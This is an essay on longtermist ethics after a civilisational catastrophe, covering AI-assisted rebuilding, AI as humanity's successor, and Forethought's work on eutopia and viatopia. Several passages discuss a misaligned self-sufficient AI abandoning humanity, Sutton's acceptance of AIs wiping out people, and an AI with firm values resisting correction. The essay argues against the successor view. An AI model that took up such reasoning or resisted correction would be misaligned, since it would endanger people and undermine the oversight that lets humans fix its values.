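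A working AI could make up for lost skills and for textbooks that assume modern tools. It could explain to someone who had never studied chemistry how to get sulphur from pyrite, then adjust its advice to the tools in their workshop.

Another reader thought people would very probably save a superintelligence if they tried. Existing hardware would run for the first couple of decades, and during that time the AI could advise people on how to preserve it. They could copy it from solid-state drives to hard drives, and later to something more durable, while it worked out how little industry was needed to keep a few copies running.

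MacAskill doubts that the old hardware would last, since capacitors dry out and solder joints crack, and he thinks survivors would struggle to make new chips. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. In their conversation, Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on workers' unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

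Electricity would be another limit. A traditional windmill that produces 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year supplies less than six kilowatts on average. This might run several powerful desktop computers with small AI models, but not a data centre. The prospects would be better after a pandemic, which would leave dams and solar farms standing, than after the imaginary war, which destroyed the power grids and chip factories.

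An AI adviser could be valuable even if the machines running it lasted only fifteen years, because people could use that time to print manuals suited to their own tools and materials. This seems much easier than keeping a superintelligence running for centuries, and the manuals would help most if work on them began while some people still remembered how industry worked.

An AI that could rebuild industry without human help would be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, so it would no longer need people. GAIA in *Horizon Zero Dawn* restores a dead planet without human help. An aligned AI with these abilities would protect humanity from a permanent collapse, but a misaligned one would have no practical reason left to keep people alive.

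### Whether AI could be a good successor

A self-sufficient AI could also carry on after everyone had died. Forethought considers a pandemic that wipes out humanity but leaves AI able to run and expand a civilisation. The AI could then build something worthless, a civilisation that flourished on its own terms, or something horrific, such as simulations in which it tortured its enemies. In *AI 2027*, a scenario quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), civilisation from Earth has "a glorious future ahead of it—but not with us".

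Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the Turing Award in 2025, sees nothing terrible in such a future. He told Jacobin, for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

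This view has much in its favor. Greaves holds that it would be no tragedy if humanity slowly evolved into another intelligent, happy species. If that is right, it is hard to see why our successors would have to be biological. Conscious machines might suffer less than people do, live on planets where people could not, and survive the long journeys between stars. They would also inherit human languages, science and music. Someone who cares about how much happiness or understanding the universe contains might conclude that a future with such successors would be better than one with humanity alone.

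But nobody knows whether machines can be conscious. If they can't, the successors' civilisation would be the busy world Bostrom describes, with no one there to enjoy it. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee good values, and an AI's willingness to kill everyone would be strong evidence that its values were bad. Sutton's comparison with children is weaker than it first appears, because parents accept that their children will outlive them but very few would accept being murdered by them.

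When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". People can agree with him about DNA and still object to the killing, because the victims would be individuals with plans, friends and children, and the happiness of later machines would not compensate any of them.

How humanity ended therefore makes a large difference. If a natural virus had already killed everyone, it would be better for conscious, contented machines to carry on than for no one to remain. This gives AI developers a reason to try to instil good values even in systems they expect to control. Forethought warns that this aim can conflict with making an AI willing to accept correction, because a system with firm moral views might resist attempts to change those views.

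None of this is a reason to hand the world over to machines while people are still alive. People and conscious machines might be able to share it, and waiting would give people time to find out whether the machines were conscious.

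## Whether "utopia or dystopia" describes the possible outcomes

A contented, self-governing Earth whose people live at the mercy of an AI is not clearly a utopia or a dystopia. The label matters because people judge a catastrophe very differently when they expect a utopia to follow it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) measured this effect in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a version of Parfit's comparison of peace and two wars.

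Their participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The researchers classed those who chose the latter difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

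Randomly chosen groups read different versions. One included a reminder to consider the long run and a note that survivors might recover. In another, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness, even if it first had to recover from the 80 per cent catastrophe. Of two others, one replaced the people with zebras and the other made the victims sterile instead of killing them. The table shows the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

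| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-run reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Promise of utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra and sterility results suggest that many people focus on the immediate victims, though the rise for sterility among Americans was not statistically significant. The promise of a good future made little difference to people who prioritized existential risk, perhaps because they already had a long and good future in mind.

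The experiments can't show how people would respond to a dystopia, because no participant read about one. Someone who thought a lasting tyranny worse than extinction would have ranked extinction above survival, and Schubert and colleagues didn't ask such people which difference was greater. In the utopian version, the future was better, but recovery was also certain, and participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. So we can't attribute the whole rise from 50 to 77 per cent to the quality of the future.

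The comparison depends heavily on how certain recovery is. Suppose that utopia is worth 100 and extinction 0, leaving aside the deaths themselves. If the survivors are sure to reach utopia, killing them loses 100. If they have an even chance of utopia and of a dystopia worth −60, their future is worth 20. The first difference, between utopia and near-extinction, is then 80, and the second, between near-extinction and extinction, is only 20. Even someone who cares only about the long run should then think the first difference greater.

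### The case for only two outcomes

Some people expect advanced AI to lead to a very good or very bad outcome, with little chance of anything in between. An aligned superintelligence could cure diseases, end poverty and prevent wars, while a misaligned one would end human control. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an alignment researcher wrote that questions about the ideal society therefore make almost no practical difference today. If people align the AI and its commander is basically well-intentioned, they can answer those questions later, during what MacAskill and Ord call a *long reflection*, a period in which a world safe from calamity would debate what the best society is.

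Bostrom has defended a similar picture more generally. In remarks that Forethought quotes in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he says the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He also mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best path over time, much as a planet's gravity pulls in objects that come close enough. If societies worked this way, survivors would only have to rebuild one that was good enough, and its remaining faults would correct themselves.

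But as MacAskill argues in his draft on Sisyphus risk, an aligned superintelligence might take decades to make the world safe. In the meantime, people might have excellent medicine while living under a constant threat of war.

Even after the danger had passed, people might not converge on the best path. An immortal dictator could find out what was morally best and not care, or avoid finding out. Groups might also divide up the resources of space. If half went to people who used them superbly and half to people who filled planets with temples to their god, the result might be about half as good as it could have been.

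People also might not take a superintelligence's moral advice. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who works for Forethought, points out in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* that nobody consulted moral philosophers before building the first factory farm. If an AI said that eating meat was terribly wrong, many people might ignore it. He still gives humanity about a one in ten chance of a near-best future, partly because people might listen.

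The alignment researcher's own argument also implies more than two outcomes. An AI can be aligned with a bad person, and the researcher acknowledges in the comment that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might prefer "chaos and suffering". The world would be very different depending on whether a good person, a bad person or nobody controlled the AI.

### What a binary view can get wrong

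Forethought gives an example in which treating the future as all or nothing leads to a worse decision. In it, terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make humanity's future 5 per cent less valuable.

Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. A policy's total effect is then

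(*P*new − *P*old) × *K*old + *P*new × (*K*new − *K*old).

The first part comes from making a good future more likely, and the second from changing how good it would be. If *K* starts at 100, the world government gains 1 and loses 5, so it does more harm than good. But maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, supports the world government.

The answer depends on the size of the risk. Suppose the descendants of the imaginary war's survivors face a 20 per cent chance that a new AI race will destroy them, and a world government would halve that risk. The gain is now 10 and the loss 4.5, so the government is worth having. A graded view can therefore lead to the same policy as a binary one, but it requires people to count what they give up.

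### Why a very good future may be a narrow target

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that humanity could avoid every obvious disaster and still lose most of what it might have achieved. They compare the best futures to an island that a ship is trying to find. They set the value of extinction at zero and define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia* has at least 90 per cent of that future's value, and a *mostly-great future* has at least half.

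They define these percentages through gambles. A future has half the value of the best feasible one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and near-term extinction.

They then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would probably consider this close to perfect, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could still have a serious moral flaw that its inhabitants didn't notice.

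One possible flaw is a society's size. If twice as many happy lives are twice as good, a society that fills only one of the roughly 20 billion galaxies it could have reached achieves about a twenty-billionth of what is possible. Another possible flaw is how it treats conscious software. People might own digital minds as property, which could be a terrible injustice. If people instead gave them the vote, the fast-multiplying digital citizens might soon outnumber everyone else, and human values might lose all influence.

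People also disagree about what makes a life go well. A planet of machines in constant bliss, with no friendships, knowledge or freedom, would be very good if only pleasant experience matters, but nearly worthless if those other things matter too. On most of these questions, every choice is unsafe according to at least one reasonable moral view.

History gives the argument some support. Since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or other grave wrongs, which often weren't obvious even to the victims. Today's world is also deeply flawed by the standards of many moral outlooks. A socialist may point to inequality, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and an environmentalist to the destruction of species.

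### Multiplying the factors

On this view, a single flaw can do so much damage because the things that make a future good multiply instead of adding up. If happiness is worth little without freedom, a world of happy but enslaved people is less than half as good as a world of happy and free ones. The following made-up figures assume that a society faces five independent challenges and that the value of its future is the product of how well it meets them.

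| How well society meets the five challenges | Average | Share of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 98% on each | 98% | 90% |
| 87% on each | 87% | 50% |
| 80% on each | 80% | 33% |
| 70% on each | 70% | 17% |
| 100% on four, 10% on one | 82% | 10% |

A society would need about 98 per cent on every challenge to reach eutopia. The table also suggests how a survivable catastrophe could do great harm without making society much worse at any one challenge. If today's world were on course for 80 per cent on each challenge, it would lose two-thirds of the possible value even without a catastrophe. If a rebuilt world were on course for 70 per cent, the catastrophe would destroy nearly half the value that humanity could otherwise expect.

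In Forethought's version, each of the five factors is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the alternatives is worth 0.034.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use another example to show what this could mean for priorities. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and would then achieve a tenth of the best feasible value, so its future is worth 8 per cent of that value in expectation. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10 per cent. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. The example compares what is at stake, not what people could achieve. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that people may not be able to do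 much to improve the long run.

### Whether the multiplication is right

The low totals depend heavily on the factors being independent. Suppose each of five factors has an even chance of being 1 or 0. If they are independent, the expected value is about 3 per cent, but if they all succeed or fail together, it is 50 per cent. Some correlation seems likely, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about animals too. Moorhouse, who posts as finm, makes the same point about correlation in the comments on MacAskill and finm (2025), *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay. If the factors were perfectly correlated, every future would be either ideal or worthless, as in the binary view.

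Carl Shulman, replying to the same summary, objected that extreme fragility is a poor reason to work on improving the future. If society is bound to get many things wrong, the future will still go badly after one of them is fixed. He thinks much more is at stake in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. In his view, it therefore matters more to prevent a disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, that would ruin one of those worlds.

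MacAskill answered that this depends on the number of factors. With five factors at 80 per cent each, perfecting one raises the value of the future from 33 to 41 per cent. With a hundred, perfecting one raises the value from about two ten-billionths to two and a half ten-billionths. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* suggests that people who work on one factor should act as if they were optimistic about the others, because their work will make the most difference if the others go well. This would give the survivors of a near-extinction a reason to work on good government even if they doubted that anyone would ever align a superintelligence.

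A more serious problem is that a model that multiplies factors between 0 and 1 can't represent a future worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives the example of people spreading suffering wild animals across the universe. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a society that was cruel in two ways would score better than one that was cruel in one way. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them unlikely. Although that is reasonable for an essay about improving good futures, the model covers utopias and disappointments but not the worst dystopias.

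### How demanding a moral view should be

Many people will reject the claim that common-sense utopia might be worth only a small fraction of something better. MacAskill and finm admit that their own intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, but they think those intuitions are mistaken.

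Someone could defend the intuition by claiming that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that common-sense utopia is already near it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since making a huge hell bigger would always make it worse. If bad futures can be almost limitlessly bad and good ones only moderately good, a tiny chance of a hell outweighs a large chance of a utopia, and early extinction may look desirable.

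OscarD suggested multiplying people's average well-being by a number that grows ever more slowly as the population rises. MacAskill replied that this view avoids one of his objections but would probably also make near-term extinction look good. He noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view.

This is a drawback, but the demanding view has one too. By Forethought's own account, it implies that people should prefer a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Survivors who had just lost nine people out of ten would have good reason to distrust any theory with that implication.

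A low percentage also doesn't mean life would be bleak. Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best feasible one could still be wildly better than today's world, and that all its joy and freedom would be real. If the survivors' great-grandchildren had enough food, good doctors and no fear of soldiers, they would be living well regardless of what happened in the other 20 billion galaxies.

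In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader named Rafael therefore proposed improving the ship, so that society reliably drifts towards better parts of the sea, rather than steering for an island it will probably miss. Moorhouse hopes that similar actions will serve both aims, such as preventing anyone from gaining too much power. Rafael replied that the aims may sometimes conflict, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement can lie in the opposite direction from the ideal. For survivors, food and security under a permanent ruler might be such an improvement.

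### Existential hope and viatopia

Some writers have proposed asking about direction instead of whether an outcome is a utopia or a dystopia. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) consider a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. They write that "potential isn't binary", so they measure each event by how much it changes the expected value of the future.

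Suppose this value is 60 before the regime takes over and 3 afterwards. The takeover is an existential catastrophe, and if the last hope of escape disappears, the fall from 3 to 0 is another. But if people escape and the value returns to 60, their escape is an *existential eucatastrophe*. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. *Existential hope* is the chance of such an event.

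Regaining today's technology might not qualify. If MacAskill is right that survivors would have a well over 95 per cent chance of regaining it, doing so would raise the expected value by less than a twentieth. A treaty that stopped rebuilt states from racing to superintelligence might qualify if it raised the chance of a good future from 20 to 60 per cent. Survivors guided by existential hope would look for opportunities like this as well as for the next threat.

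*Viatopia* is MacAskill's word for a society that is "on track for a near-best future", whatever that future turns out to be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares it to a teenager's education, which is useful before the teenager has chosen a career. He distrusts detailed plans for an ideal society because so many past utopias now look dystopian. But he thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach the futurist Kevin Kelly calls *protopianism*, can't help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

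He lists things that would help a society whatever it wanted to become: material abundance, scientific knowledge, trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. The society should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time.

The 800 million survivors of the imaginary war would have little of this at first, and they would have to be protopians while they were hungry. To aim for viatopia, they would need to solve urgent problems in ways they could later undo. For instance, they might give an emergency ruler power for three years rather than for life. Viatopia would also exclude some pleasant societies, such as a peaceful and fair village that had banned all new knowledge, because they would not be on the way to anything much better.

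The items on MacAskill's list can conflict. Survivors would need industry for abundance, but industry would eventually bring back the ability to build dangerous AI. They would have to decide how much safety to establish before growing rich, which the list doesn't specify. One reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that there would be enough public will to slow down even now. Another suggested that society should never settle on a final answer about how to live, even in the very long run. That would guard against locking in a mistake, but a society that never settled anything could also lose good institutions.

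### Ustopia and critical utopia

The novelist Margaret Atwood combined "utopia" and "dystopia" into *ustopia* because she thinks each contains a hidden version of the other. She explained the word in *In Other Worlds* (2011), a book of essays on science fiction. In her novel *Oryx and Crake* (2003), for example, a scientist called Crake tries to create a paradise by releasing a plague that kills almost everyone, leaving the Earth to gentle, leaf-eating people he has designed to be free of jealousy and religion. They soon start to develop a religion anyway.

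Survivors who applied Atwood's idea would look for the people who give something up for a good society, such as the households in *Bannerless* that are not allowed to have children. They would also notice what is worth keeping in a bad society, such as a clinic that a dictator runs well. But the idea doesn't help them compare societies. If every society contains both good and bad, survivors still have to judge how much of each there is, since a limit on births, for example, is much less terrible than a plague.

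The literary scholar Tom Moylan wrote in 1986 about the *critical utopias* of the 1970s, novels that kept the hope of a better society but gave up the claim to a perfect one. *The Low Bar* (2024), a review of a novel about a future commune in New York, quotes Moylan's view that people must engage with the world as it is while keeping a "steadfast commitment to the transformed horizon". The review finds the same approach in recent fiction about this century's crises.

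Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) is among the best known of the earlier novels. Its anarchists live on a barren moon, own no property, and share what little there is, even in a famine. They have no government to censor anyone, but the physicist Shevek finds that jealous colleagues and public disapproval can obstruct his work almost as effectively. He still believes in the society's principles and tries to make it live up to them.

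Survivors could easily end up in Shevek's position. A settlement that survived ten years of hunger by sharing food might come to treat every rule from those years as sacred, including rules about whom to turn away. A critical utopian would keep the sharing and let people born after the famine debate the other rules.
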